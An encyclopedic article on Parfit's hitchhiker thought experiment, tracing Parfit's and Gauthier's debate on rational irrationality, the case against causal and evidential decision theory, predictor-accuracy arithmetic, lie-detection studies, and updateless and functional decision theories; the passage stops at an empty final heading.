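# Parfit's Hitchhiker and Causal Decision Theory

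## What is Parfit's hitchhiker, and what did Parfit use it to show?

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment about self-interest, promises and rational choice. A traveller is stuck in a desert without any money on them. A driver stops and is willing to take the traveller to town for a fee due on arrival, but only if the driver expects to be paid. The driver is good at telling who will pay. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing more by paying. But the driver would foresee a refusal, so a traveller who would refuse is left in the desert, while one who would pay gets to town and loses the fee. The question is whether a rational traveller pays.

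In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit used the case to test a theory of rationality based on self-interest. Decision theorists later used it to challenge causal decision theory, usually in a version where the traveller will die without the lift.

### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists commonly rank acts by expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Parfit's example, an act with nine chances in ten of bringing some benefit B, and one chance in ten of bringing a loss twice as large, has an expected benefit of 9/10 × B − 1/10 × 2B, or seven-tenths of B.

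The main theories disagree about which probabilities belong in the sum. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility given that one does it, so an act can score well merely because it is evidence of something good that it does not cause. CDT is more widely accepted, as *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, a paper that argues for a rival theory, concedes.

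Newcomb's problem separates the two. According to the encyclopedia entry *Newcomb's problem*, William Newcomb of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory devised it and the philosopher Robert Nozick first analysed it in print in 1969. A player faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that contains either $1 million or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the player would take only that box.

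Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100. The expected payout is $990,000 given that the player takes only the opaque box, and $11,000 given that the player takes both, so EDT recommends taking only the opaque box. CDT recommends taking both, because the choice cannot alter what the opaque box already contains, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever it contains. Parfit's hitchhiker shares the feature that makes this problem hard, in that somebody acts on a forecast of the agent's choice before the agent makes it.

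### The case in *Reasons and Persons*

Parfit's version is milder than later ones. The narrator is driving through a desert at midnight when his car breaks down. He stops the only other driver around, a stranger, and promises a great reward for a lift home, which he can pay only when they get there. He is transparent, meaning that he cannot deceive others, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", Parfit's phrase for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise. The stranger knows this too, so the narrator spends the night in the desert.

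Nobody is dying in Parfit's passage, which targets what he calls the Self-interest Theory, or S, and doesn't mention CDT. According to S, each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his life go as well as possible for him. He therefore has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself, and it is irrational for him to do what he believes will be worse for himself. In risky cases, the rational act is the one with the greatest expected benefit to him. S is about what to aim at, whereas CDT is about how to rank acts given an aim, so an argument about S does not automatically apply to CDT.

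Parfit is examining the charge that S is self-defeating. He calls a theory "indirectly individually self-defeating" when someone who tries to achieve the aims it gives him will, on the whole, achieve them less well than if he had not tried. He is interested in cases where a person makes no mistakes in pursuing his interests but still loses out because of his disposition. He sets aside people who pursue their interests badly, like a thief who steals whenever he thinks he is safe and keeps getting caught.

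His first example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. The desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to exhaustion and spells of depression. If she cared less she would avoid the collapses, but she would find her work boring and be worse off overall. The trouble with Kate is that the example depends on measuring her interests by her happiness. Anyone who thinks a life goes well when the person's strongest desires come true can reply that overwork is giving Kate just what she wants. Parfit brings in the desert to meet that reply. The narrator would have been better off trustworthy, whichever account of self-interest one prefers. (Nor, in Parfit's view, could he simply decide to keep his promise, since he knows that he would not keep it.)

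So S is indirectly self-defeating when applied to this man, but Parfit argues that it does not therefore fail in its own terms. It would do so only if it required people to be never self-denying, and it does not. S does rank that disposition as the supremely rational one to have, but the only substantive aim it gives anyone is that his life go well. Having the supremely rational disposition is not a separate aim. Making oneself trustworthy is an act, and S applies to it as to any other. Since the narrator would be better off trustworthy, S implies that he should become so if he can, and that he is irrational if he does not. Parfit compares S to a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient refuses and dies, the doctor is not open to criticism.

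The condition "if he can" matters because some people may be incapable of doing what they believe to be irrational. They could become trustworthy only by changing their beliefs about what rationality requires. Under S, they should then try to believe some other theory, perhaps with the help of a hypnotist who also makes them forget the treatment. Parfit accepts this implication, calls such a theory self-effacing, and argues that a self-effacing theory could still be the best one. He sees no reason to assume that the truth about rationality is less convoluted than that, though we might hope it is.

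### Rational irrationality

Suppose the narrator makes himself trustworthy, gets his lift and pays. Under S, paying is irrational because he knows it makes him worse off. Yet S also implies that he should have become disposed to act irrationally, which seems like a reason to reject S.

Parfit's answer is a story he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict*. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber threatens to kill the man's children one by one unless he opens his safe within five minutes. Opening it would not protect the family, because they could describe the getaway car, which gives the robber a motive to kill them all. So the man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. He reels about the room, says that he loves his children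 and invites the robber to kill them. Threats and torture don't work on someone in this state, so the robber's best course is to leave.

Parfit says that taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. He calls this combination "rational irrationality". The case therefore refutes the principle that if it is rational to give oneself a motive, and would be irrational to get rid of it, then acting on that motive cannot be irrational. It also answers the complaint that a theory must not make irrational acts unavoidable, since the man acts irrationally either in declining the drug or after taking it.

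The robbery is good evidence for the general possibility but weaker evidence about the hitchhiker. The drugged man no longer responds to reasons at all, while the trustworthy traveller thinks about what he owes and pays because he promised. One can agree that the drugged man's acts are crazy and still doubt that the traveller's payment is irrational in the same sense.

### The dispute with Gauthier

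The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier rejected it. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, the main argument of Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because having it brings the highest utility one can attain in practice, and that once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier called someone with this disposition a constrained maximizer, and someone who goes for the greatest gain every time a straightforward maximizer. In the desert, a driver would pick up the constrained maximizer and leave the straightforward one. On Gauthier's view, the constrained maximizer then pays and is rational in doing so.

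One could object that the best disposition is to look trustworthy and cheat when it is safe. Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" to do this reliably. Parfit grants this for the sake of argument, and even supposes that cheap lie detectors have made everyone transparent. He argues that S still could not support the belief that it is rational to keep a promise when doing so is worse for oneself, even if S implied that everyone should adopt that belief. The belief contradicts S, so it is false if S is true. And if S is false, its implications about what people should believe are no evidence for the belief.

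In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, his 2001 reply to Gauthier, Parfit credits this dilemma to the philosopher Shelly Kagan and reports that Gauthier changed his argument in response. Gauthier stopped using S as a premise and argued directly that we do better if we accept his view. Parfit thinks this still confuses a belief that benefits those who hold it with one that is true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only men named Bertie who wear pink bow ties can act rationally, the belief would benefit them but still be false. Gauthier himself had conceded that a demon could make it rational to hold false beliefs about rationality.

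The dilemma shows only that Gauthier cannot derive his view from S, so Parfit uses a separate case to argue that the view is wrong. Two transparent people share a desert island. One makes himself a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, and enslaves the other by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. The slave frees himself by becoming a "threat-ignorer", since nobody gains by threatening a person who is known to ignore threats. Then the threat-fulfiller has a lapse of memory and threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. The former slave refuses, as he is now disposed to do, and both die. It was rational for him to acquire this disposition, but Parfit thinks the refusal is plainly irrational, because it is disastrous for him and better for no one.

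Gauthier's first response, in 1986, was "We are unmoved". He later weakened his view. On the revised view, as Parfit reports it, acting on a disposition is rational only while one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better, and a fatal threat removes that reason. Parfit then changes the story so that this condition is met. In the new version, the man would have died years ago had he not become a threat-ignorer, and a rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. His disposition has done him more good than the harm it will now do, so the revised view still implies that it is rational for him to refuse and die.

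Gauthier could retreat again and count an act as rational only if the disposition behind it benefits the agent at the time. That solves the island case but undermines the defence of promise-keeping. The stranded narrator needs to be trustworthy at the roadside, but once he is home, he would do better to lose the trait long enough to avoid paying the driver. The versions of the principle that make it rational to pay him also make it rational to die over a coconut.

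Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, tries to separate the two by looking at how a person deliberates. His example resembles the desert case. Two farmers would both gain by harvesting together, but one farmer's crop ripens a week earlier, so he would receive help first, and he is about to sell up and retire to Florida. He gets the help only if he can sincerely promise to return it, and he cannot sincerely promise what he expects to have sufficient reason not to do. Gauthier concludes that we should judge ways of deliberating by their whole effect on how a life goes, including the options they open up. When the time comes to keep a commitment, the agent should compare how his life will go if he keeps it with how he would have expected it to go had he never made it. He should keep the commitment if his life will go at least as well. Otherwise, the commitment was foolish and he may do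 whatever is now best for him.

By this test the traveller pays, provided that the lift was worth more to him than the reward. Someone who has offered $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50 also pays, as long as he is still better off than he would have been with no deal. Gauthier applies the same reasoning to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a rich donor gives you a million dollars if at midnight you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. Whether you get the money is settled before you drink. Gauthier would drink, and thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

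By contrast, carrying out a threat that has failed is normally irrational, because it normally leaves a person worse off than if he had never made the threat. On this point Gauthier withdrew part of his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. He still allowed threats that belong to a policy that is beneficial overall, but no longer "apocalyptic" ones, which would do more harm if carried out than the policy could ever do good.

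He acknowledged that the new test rules out some worthwhile bargains. In one example, returning a neighbour's help has an 80 per cent chance of leaving the farmer with a payoff of 8 and a 20 per cent chance of leaving him with nothing, for an average of 6.4, compared with the 5 he gets alone. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word leaves him worse off than no deal, so the only promise he can sincerely make is to help if he is lucky. That promise is worth 8 to the neighbour, who can get 9 by not helping, so there is no deal. Making single promises part of a general policy recovers some of these bargains, but not all. Parfit's amended island case also seems to remain an objection to the new test, since a man who would otherwise have died years ago has still gained from his commitment on the day it kills him.

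Gauthier objects that on his opponent's view, a rational person has to outwit her own rationality to get what she wants, which she wouldn't have to do on another account of rationality. He doesn't claim that the view is inconsistent, and he says in a footnote that the opponent might be Parfit. Parfit isn't persuaded by the objection, because he thinks the world can reward irrationality and a good theory should allow for this.

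The underlying disagreement is about whether the payment is part of the plan that gets the traveller home. It first came up over nuclear retaliation. In *Devil's Bargains* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis accepted the apparent paradox that it may be right to form a conditional intention to retaliate and wrong to fulfil it. Gauthier answered that one cannot endorse a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit replied that the policy does not require the acts, because its success depends on the intention or the disposition, and the acts are "merely the unwelcome side-effects". He is surely right about causes, since the driver has already done the driving by the time the traveller pays. But unless he later changes, a transparent traveller can have the disposition at the roadside only if he is really going to pay, and it is open to dispute whether one should judge the payment on its own.

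Gauthier eventually went further than either of his earlier positions and gave up the "dogma that individual actions are rational only if maximizing", as Hurley describes in *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's collected papers of 2022. He replaced it with a standard of Pareto-optimality, on which rational people do not settle for an outcome when another would be better for some of them and worse for none. A ride followed by payment is better for both driver and traveller than no ride.

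Others returned to the view Gauthier had abandoned. *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* repairs his 1980s formulation and compares it with CDT, arguing that appeals to intuition cannot decide between them and that the dispositional theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. On LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* reports a common background assumption very close to Gauthier's principle, that it is rational to act in accordance with the dispositions one would wish to have.

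## Why does causal decision theory leave the traveller in the desert?

Decision theorists now discuss the version of the case that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) described on LessWrong in *Timeless Decision Theory*. A traveller is running out of water and will soon die. A driver stops and says he will take her to town if it is in his interest, then asks whether she will give him $100 from a cash machine when they get there. Both are perfectly selfish and reason like the ideal players of game theory. The driver is also Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading fleeting facial expressions. The traveller wishes she could truthfully say yes, but she realises that once she is in town she will have no motive to pay. She says yes anyway, and the driver tells her she is lying and drives off.

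*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the fare at $1,000 and treats dying in the desert as a loss equivalent to $1,000,000. The driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy but cannot enforce payment. Dollars here stand for units of utility, so each one is worth as much to the traveller as any other.

The case has changed since 1984. Parfit's narrator offers a "great reward" and loses a night's sleep when the stranger turns him down, whereas the traveller in later versions dies because he would not pay a small fee. Parfit's narrator is transparent because he blushes when he lies. Later versions rely instead on the driver's skill at detecting lies, and Yudkowsky and Soares give that skill an error rate. Parfit used the case to test a theory about what to aim at, and he thought the theory survived. Yudkowsky presents the traveller's death as the standard result of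 CDT and as a reason to want another theory.

Her selfishness does not matter much. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, points out that an act utilitarian, who always does what is best for everyone overall, can end up in the same position. Suppose the traveller is one, and would do more good with the $1,000 than the driver would. Once she is in town, keeping the money is the best act by her impartial standard, and a driver who foresees this has no reason to stop.

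### Working backwards from the town

Staying in the desert counts as 0. Once in town, the traveller ends up with 999,000 if she pays and 1,000,000 if she refuses. She has already had the ride and neither choice can change that, so CDT recommends refusing.

At the roadside, the traveller can work this out. She knows which theory she follows, so she knows she will not pay in town and cannot honestly promise to. A dishonest promise fools this driver one time in a hundred. CDT never recommends staying in the desert, and if she had $1,000 with her, she would hand it over at the roadside. But she has to pay in town, when paying can no longer get her anything.

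Before either has met the driver, a payer's expected utility is almost a hundred times as high as a refuser's. Here, 99 per cent accuracy means that the driver recognises 99 in 100 payers and 99 in 100 refusers. The payer's expected utility is therefore 0.99 × 999,000, or 989,010, and the refuser's is 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000.

These sums, 989,010 and 10,000, rank types of traveller, though, whereas CDT ranks acts. A traveller who has reached town chooses between paying, which leaves 999,000, and not paying, which leaves 1,000,000. A causal decision theorist can agree that it is much better to be a payer while denying that this is any reason to pay. Greene observes that the big loss comes before the agent has any choice to make.

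The result also depends on several stipulations, and Greene lists the main ones for Parfit's story. The traveller must care only about getting home as cheaply as possible, so she puts no value on keeping her word or rewarding someone who helped her. The driver must have no way to make a refusal cost her $1,000 or more. She must also be unable, at the roadside, to bind herself or change the choice she will face later. Refusing must not damage her reputation either. If it carried a one-in-twenty chance of losing $30,000 of business, it would cost her $1,500 on average, and under CDT she should pay. The same would be true if she expected to feel guilt that she would pay more than $1,000 to avoid. Most real debts break at least one of these stipulations, which is why CDT supports paying a taxi fare.

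### How good a judge does the driver have to be?

A driver who is right 99 times in 100 sounds like something out of science fiction, but the payer's advantage does not depend on him. Let B be the value of the ride, c the fare, and p the probability that the driver judges a traveller correctly, whichever type she is. A payer expects p(B − c) and a refuser expects (1 − p)B. The payer does better when

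p(B − c) > (1 − p)B, which is the same as p > B/(2B − c).

With a fare of $1,000 and a life worth $1,000,000, the break-even accuracy is 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03 per cent.

The break-even accuracy is this low because the fare is so small compared with the value of being rescued, which depends on the driver's judgement. If he tossed a coin, the payer would expect 499,500 and the refuser 500,000, giving the refuser a lead of 500. Each percentage point of accuracy above 50% adds 9,990 to the payer's expected value and takes 10,000 from the refuser's, so about a fortieth of a point cancels that lead.

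The higher the fare, the more accurately the driver must predict whether the traveller will pay before refusers do worse than payers. The break-even accuracy is two-thirds if the fare is half the value of the ride, and about 91 per cent if it is nine-tenths. Parfit's narrator, who offers a great reward to avoid a night in his car, may therefore need to be very transparent before he loses by being a refuser. The dying traveller loses by being one with almost any attentive driver, if he acts on his impression of her.

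Greene finds a similar threshold, 50.05 per cent, for the ordinary Newcomb problem with $1,000 and $1,000,000, and concludes that situations like the hitchhiker's are common. People predict our behaviour when they decide whether to marry us or to give us tenure, parole or a security clearance. In many of these cases, penalties for letting people down later give a causal decision theorist ordinary reasons not to.

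Another of Greene's examples is harder to explain away. A runner who usually does four laps of the park can't face it today, so he makes a deal with himself to do only three. But he foresees that after the third lap, a fourth will seem best. Knowing he will break the deal, he stays at home and gets no exercise. Here the same person is both driver and traveller, and nobody else can punish him or think less of him.

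### What the driver needs to know

We need to settle what the driver has to be accurate about before asking how accurate people are. Philosophers have described transparent agents differently. Parfit's narrator cannot hide his beliefs, at least on the usual view that lying means asserting something one believes to be false. Gauthier imagined people who are directly aware of one another's dispositions. John Broome used a story about visible intentions.

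In Broome's story, a shepherd bringing his flock down a mountain meets a wolf in a narrow pass. If the wolf attacks, it will probably catch only a scrawny sheep, but half the flock will die of fright or go over a cliff. Both would do better if the wolf let the flock through and the shepherd then handed over his juiciest lamb. But once the flock is safe, the shepherd has no reason to give up the lamb, and the wolf can tell what he intends. Gauthier's farmers, who would both gain by harvesting together, are in the same position. Their story goes back to David Hume, whose two farmers each lose a harvest because neither trusts the other to return a day's work.

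Greene gives each story the same payoffs, with $1,000 for the fare, the help or the lamb and $1,000,000 for the ride, the harvest or the flock. This makes them the same decision problem, apart from what the other party can see. Greene argues that beliefs, dispositions and intentions are all the wrong thing to look for. If the driver sees that the traveller believes she will pay, but he expects her to change her mind in town, he has no reason to take her. If he sees that she believes she won't pay, but he expects her to relent, he does have a reason. Dispositions and intentions can also change between the desert and the town, so they matter to him only as evidence of what she will do.

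Greene therefore defines transparency as being open to reliable prediction. The traveller is transparent if she has a high chance of rescue given that she would pay, say 90 per cent, and a low chance given that she would not, say 10 per cent. (On this view Kavka's toxin puzzle, where the money depends on an intention, is a different problem.)

This seems right, and it exposes a gap in the modern versions, where the driver detects lies. A traveller who follows CDT but hasn't thought ahead could sincerely believe that she will pay, so even a perfect lie detector would pass her. In town she thinks it through for the first time and keeps the money. Yudkowsky and Soares close the gap by assuming that their agents are smart enough to know what they will do when they arrive. Under that assumption, a driver who can tell whether the traveller is lying can also tell whether she will pay.

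### Can people tell who will keep faith?

Evolutionary theory does not settle whether drivers or travellers should be better at this game. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* explains that evolution should favour skill at reading people, because meeting cheats is harmful, but also skill at fooling them, because cheating brings gains.

People are only slightly better than chance at detecting lies in general. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had to tell lies from truths in real time without special training or equipment. They were right 54 per cent of the time, identifying 47 per cent of the lies and 61 per cent of the true statements.

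Suppose the driver is no better than that, and every traveller promises to pay. A payer, who is telling the truth, has a 61 per cent chance of a ride, with an expected value of $609,390 after the fare. A refuser, who is lying, has a 53 per cent chance, with an expected value of $530,000. The payer does much better, and would keep doing better until the fare reached about $131,000. So paying still seems to be better in the life-or-death version with an ordinary driver, but a traveller who offered a fifth of what the ride was worth would do better as a refuser.

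The real Ekman may not be much of an exception. He and his colleagues reported that some groups, including secret service agents, are unusually good at spotting lies. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* reports that critics have attributed those results to a statistical fluke. It also gives average scores of about 55 per cent for professionals such as police officers and judges and 53 per cent for novices.

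A 1993 experiment by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan comes closer to the desert case than lie detection does, because it tested whether people could predict what others would do. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Mutual cooperation paid $2 each and mutual defection $1 each, while someone who defected on a cooperator got $3 and left the other with nothing. The 99 participants first talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that the game would follow. They could make promises, but nobody could enforce them. Each then predicted what the other two would do. Their 198 predictions were more accurate than chance, even though anyone planning to defect had a good reason to seem trustworthy.

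Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three more studies along these lines. The first found no evidence of accurate prediction, but the other two did. They then pooled all six available studies and found that the odds of someone predicting cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the other player was a cooperator (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). If people are equally good at recognising cooperators and defectors, this means about 60 per cent accuracy, and the bottom of the interval means about 54 per cent. The results varied a lot between studies, which makes the average less reliable. Sparks and colleagues also acknowledge that the players were mostly students who might meet again, so some may have cooperated only to protect their reputations.

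The ability to detect defectors seems to disappear when people don't know that a game is coming. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes and only then told them about the prisoner's dilemma. The students correctly guessed how others had played towards them in 109 of 206 cases, against 108.1 expected by chance. Most of them seem to have assumed that others would treat them as they had treated others, since 87 per cent of guesses matched the guesser's own move. This is a weaker test of the hitchhiker case, because nobody in the conversation had been asked for a promise or had any reason to fake one, whereas the driver asks the traveller directly whether she will pay.

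A more recent experiment raises a different worry. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, asked 422 people online to guess the choices of 94 players in a similar game. Some saw a two- or three-second video of the player, some a photograph, some only the player's gender, and some only an identification number. People who knew only the gender beat chance, photographs were no better than gender labels, and videos were no better than photographs. In the first round, 86 per cent of the women and 61 per cent of the men cooperated.

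A driver who relied on that difference would be right more than half the time, but he would be no more likely to leave behind a woman who was going to refuse than one who was going to pay. To meet the break-even figure, he has to tell apart travellers who look alike but will act differently. The face-to-face experiments suggest that people can do this a little when they have talked about the choice beforehand, and that small ability is enough when a life is at stake.

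### Evidential decision theory and the transparent Newcomb problem

EDT doesn't rescue the traveller either, even though it recommends taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem the player hasn't seen inside the opaque box, so leaving the $1,000 behind is evidence that it contains the larger prize. The traveller in town already knows that she got the ride, so paying gives her no further evidence about it and only leaves her $1,000 poorer. EDT, like CDT, assigns a value of 999,000 to paying and 1,000,000 to refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the driver leaves followers of both theories to die.

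EDT and CDT would disagree if we changed the order of events. Suppose the driver has made up his mind, but the traveller must decide before she hears his answer whether to authorise a payment that goes through only if she reaches town. EDT recommends authorising it because doing so would be strong evidence that he has decided to take her, while CDT recommends against it because it would not cause him to take her. In the usual story she knows his answer before she chooses, so the two theories agree.

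Newcomb's problem has a version with the same feature. In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Greene calls the open one, the player can see into both boxes before choosing. As Yudkowsky and Soares set it up, the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicted that the player would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. They argue that this is equivalent to the hitchhiker. Finding the box full corresponds to arriving in town, and leaving the $1,000 corresponds to paying the driver. The sums match as well. A player who would leave the $1,000 only when the other box is full does better than one who would always take it if the predictor is more than 50.03 per cent accurate. (Greene's slightly higher figure is for the ordinary problem, in which someone who takes only the opaque box gives up the $1,000 even when that box is empty.)

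The wording of the prediction matters. Yudkowsky's post mentions a variant from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* in which the predictor fills the box only if the player would leave the $1,000 whether the box looked full or empty. This differs slightly from the hitchhiker's problem, because the driver expects nothing from people he leaves in the desert.

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had used a similar case in 1978 to defend CDT. Critics of the theory had objected that people who take only the opaque box usually end up rich and people who take both usually do not. Gibbard and Harper imagined a player who sees what is in the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. In this case EDT also recommends taking the $1,000, so its followers end up poor too. If ending up poor refutes CDT, it refutes EDT as well. Parfit's hitchhiker supports the same reply, so it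 gives no reason to prefer EDT to CDT, though it may be a reason to look for a theory that differs from both.

Greene uses the comparison to make a further point against EDT. A player who hasn't yet looked in the opaque box knows that EDT would recommend taking the $1,000 whether she found the box full or empty. Yet until she looks, EDT recommends leaving the money. CDT recommends taking it both before and after she looks. In this respect CDT is the more consistent theory, although its followers do worse in the ordinary problem and no better in the transparent one.

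If the hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem are equivalent, it is puzzling that people react to them differently. Yudkowsky and Soares say that many people think the traveller should pay, but that the most common view of the transparent Newcomb problem is that the player should take both boxes. They suggest that death in the desert stands out in the first problem and the money left in the box stands out in the second, or that the hitchhiker has moral overtones, since a traveller who keeps the money betrays someone who saved her life. They distrust intuitions that depend so much on how a problem is told, and favour FDT, which recommends paying the driver and leaving the $1,000. But a defender of CDT can also appeal to the moral overtones. If people think the traveller should pay because she owes the driver her life, their intuition is about gratitude and promises, and by stipulation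 she cares about neither.

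## How do updateless and functional theories come to pay, and is their success an argument for them?

Under both CDT and EDT, the traveller treats the ride as settled when deciding whether to pay, so she refuses. Several writers have since developed theories under which she pays, even though she is selfish and nobody can force her to.

Yudkowsky and Soares trace the transparent Newcomb problem to Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) and count the book among the forerunners of their own theory, functional decision theory (FDT). Yudkowsky's first attempt was timeless decision theory, which he discussed on LessWrong in 2009 and set out in the 2010 paper *Timeless Decision Theory*. It adds the agent's own computation to the diagrams that causal decision theorists use, so that her choice and an accurate prediction of it can both depend on the same computation. In August 2009 the computer engineer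 Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which asks readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and observations, and it must pick an output. The *Timeline of decision theory* notes that the post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory" (UDT). Yudkowsky and Soares, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced FDT in 2017.

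### How the updateless traveller decides

Under UDT, an agent does whatever the best policy prescribes, where a policy is a rule that says what to do for each thing she might observe. According to the LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, she judges policies by her prior beliefs, meaning those she held before making the observation. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the calculation as

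EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where f is a policy, E is a possible course of events, U(E) is its utility and M(f, E) is its probability if the agent follows f. She works out this sum for every policy before receiving any input, and keeps the policy with the highest total. When an input arrives, she looks up what that policy prescribes and does it.

Finding herself in town is the only input that calls for a choice from the traveller. Paying on arrival scores 989,010 and refusing scores 10,000. A causal decision theorist accepts both figures but thinks they only rank types of traveller. Under UDT, she chooses her action by these figures, so she pays. She doesn't recalculate in town with the probability of the ride raised to 1.

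This can make an updateless agent sound as if she ignores what she learns. The philosopher William MacAskill raises that worry in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Suppose someone thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and found she prefers hummus. MacAskill says that if she goes by her prior, she should choose avocado, which is absurd. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, answers in the comments that the policy with the highest prior value is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to like. An updateless agent can therefore respond to evidence as much as anyone. She differs from followers of CDT and EDT in cases like the traveller's, where her chance of making an observation depends on how she would respond to it.

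### How the functional traveller decides

Yudkowsky and Soares state FDT's rule beside CDT's, using a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It starts with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. To "do" something, in Pearl's sense, is to set one variable by hand, recompute everything downstream of it and leave the rest alone. If V is the value of the outcome and x is what the agent has observed, then, leaving out the symbols for her beliefs and her diagram, the rules are:

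- CDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x).
- FDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(x) = a)).

A causal decision theorist compares her options by supposing that she performs each physical act, and she treats her observation as a known fact. A functional decision theorist instead supposes that her decision procedure gives each possible output, and she uses her observation only to identify which output she is choosing, here the one for the input "in town".

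Changing that output changes more than her act, because of what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both results depend on the same sum, so if the sum had a different answer, both results would be different. If both calculators are pink, their colours are merely correlated, since buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. On this view, an accurate prediction is related to the predicted choice in the same way that the two calculators' results are related to each other.

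The traveller's own forecast links her choice in town to the driver's decision in the desert. The Alignment Forum's entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains that when the driver asks whether she will pay, she has to predict what her procedure will do in town. She can truthfully say yes only if its output there is to pay. If its output is to refuse, the driver can tell from her face.

Once she is in town, the ride is certain under CDT's rule, so paying leaves 999,000 and refusing leaves 1,000,000. Under FDT's rule, she first sets the output for "in town" to "pay". Her earlier forecast changes to match, the driver believes her 99 times in 100, and the value is the payer's 989,010. She then sets the output to "refuse". The driver catches the lie 99 times in 100, and the value is the refuser's 10,000. So she pays, without thinking that paying sends a signal back in time. When she imagines refusing,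 she imagines having probably died in the desert, although she can see that she is in town.

The same method gives 990,010 for leaving the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem and 11,000 for taking it. Both figures are 1,000 higher than the traveller's because every outcome is worth 1,000 more than the matching outcome in her case. For instance, a player who finds the second box empty still takes the $1,000, while a traveller left in the desert has nothing.

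Whether FDT recommends paying therefore depends heavily on how the driver makes his prediction. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. This predictor runs nothing like the player's decision procedure, so the prediction seems merely correlated with the choice, and FDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Likewise, an FDT traveller would not pay a driver who predicted from her sex alone, as some of Schniter and Shields's participants had to. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motivation for FDT, since the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Demski is willing to accept the result. In the hitchhiker case, it seems right for a selfish traveller, because this driver would have made the same decision whatever she was going to do.

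### Which part of the theory gets the driver paid?

FDT departs from CDT in two ways. It evaluates the agent's response from the standpoint she had before her observation, and it counts logical dependence as well as physical causation. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate these two departures in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. They pair each variable in a causal diagram with a second variable, which represents the mechanism that determines how the first responds to its causes. For a decision, that mechanism is the agent's decision rule. One can then choose whether to intervene on the rule or on the act and, separately, whether to read the arrows as physical causation or as logical dependence.

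They try the combinations on the transparent Newcomb problem. A version of CDT that chooses a rule, and doesn't take the full box as given, leaves the $1,000 behind, as FDT does. A version of FDT that keeps the logical arrows but takes the full box as given picks up the $1,000. Since the two problems have the same structure, the first of these theories pays the driver and the second refuses. It is updatelessness that gets him paid. (Choosing a rule is not enough by itself. If the traveller compares rules while taking it as given that she is in town, the rule of paying just costs her $1,000.)

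Logical dependence matters when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code. Physically changing what one copy does doesn't affect the other, so updateless CDT defects, while FDT cooperates. But the driver isn't the traveller's twin, and if she had followed a different rule all along, that would have physically caused him to form a different impression of her.

This does not show that an orthodox causal decision theorist can pay. Updateless CDT keeps CDT's view of causation, but it ranks rules that were already in place at the roadside, and by the time she reaches town she can no longer choose one of them. The hitchhiker case is also a poor argument for FDT over other updateless theories, because UDT, updateless CDT and an updateless version of EDT all get her home. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for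 FDT.

### Do payers do better?

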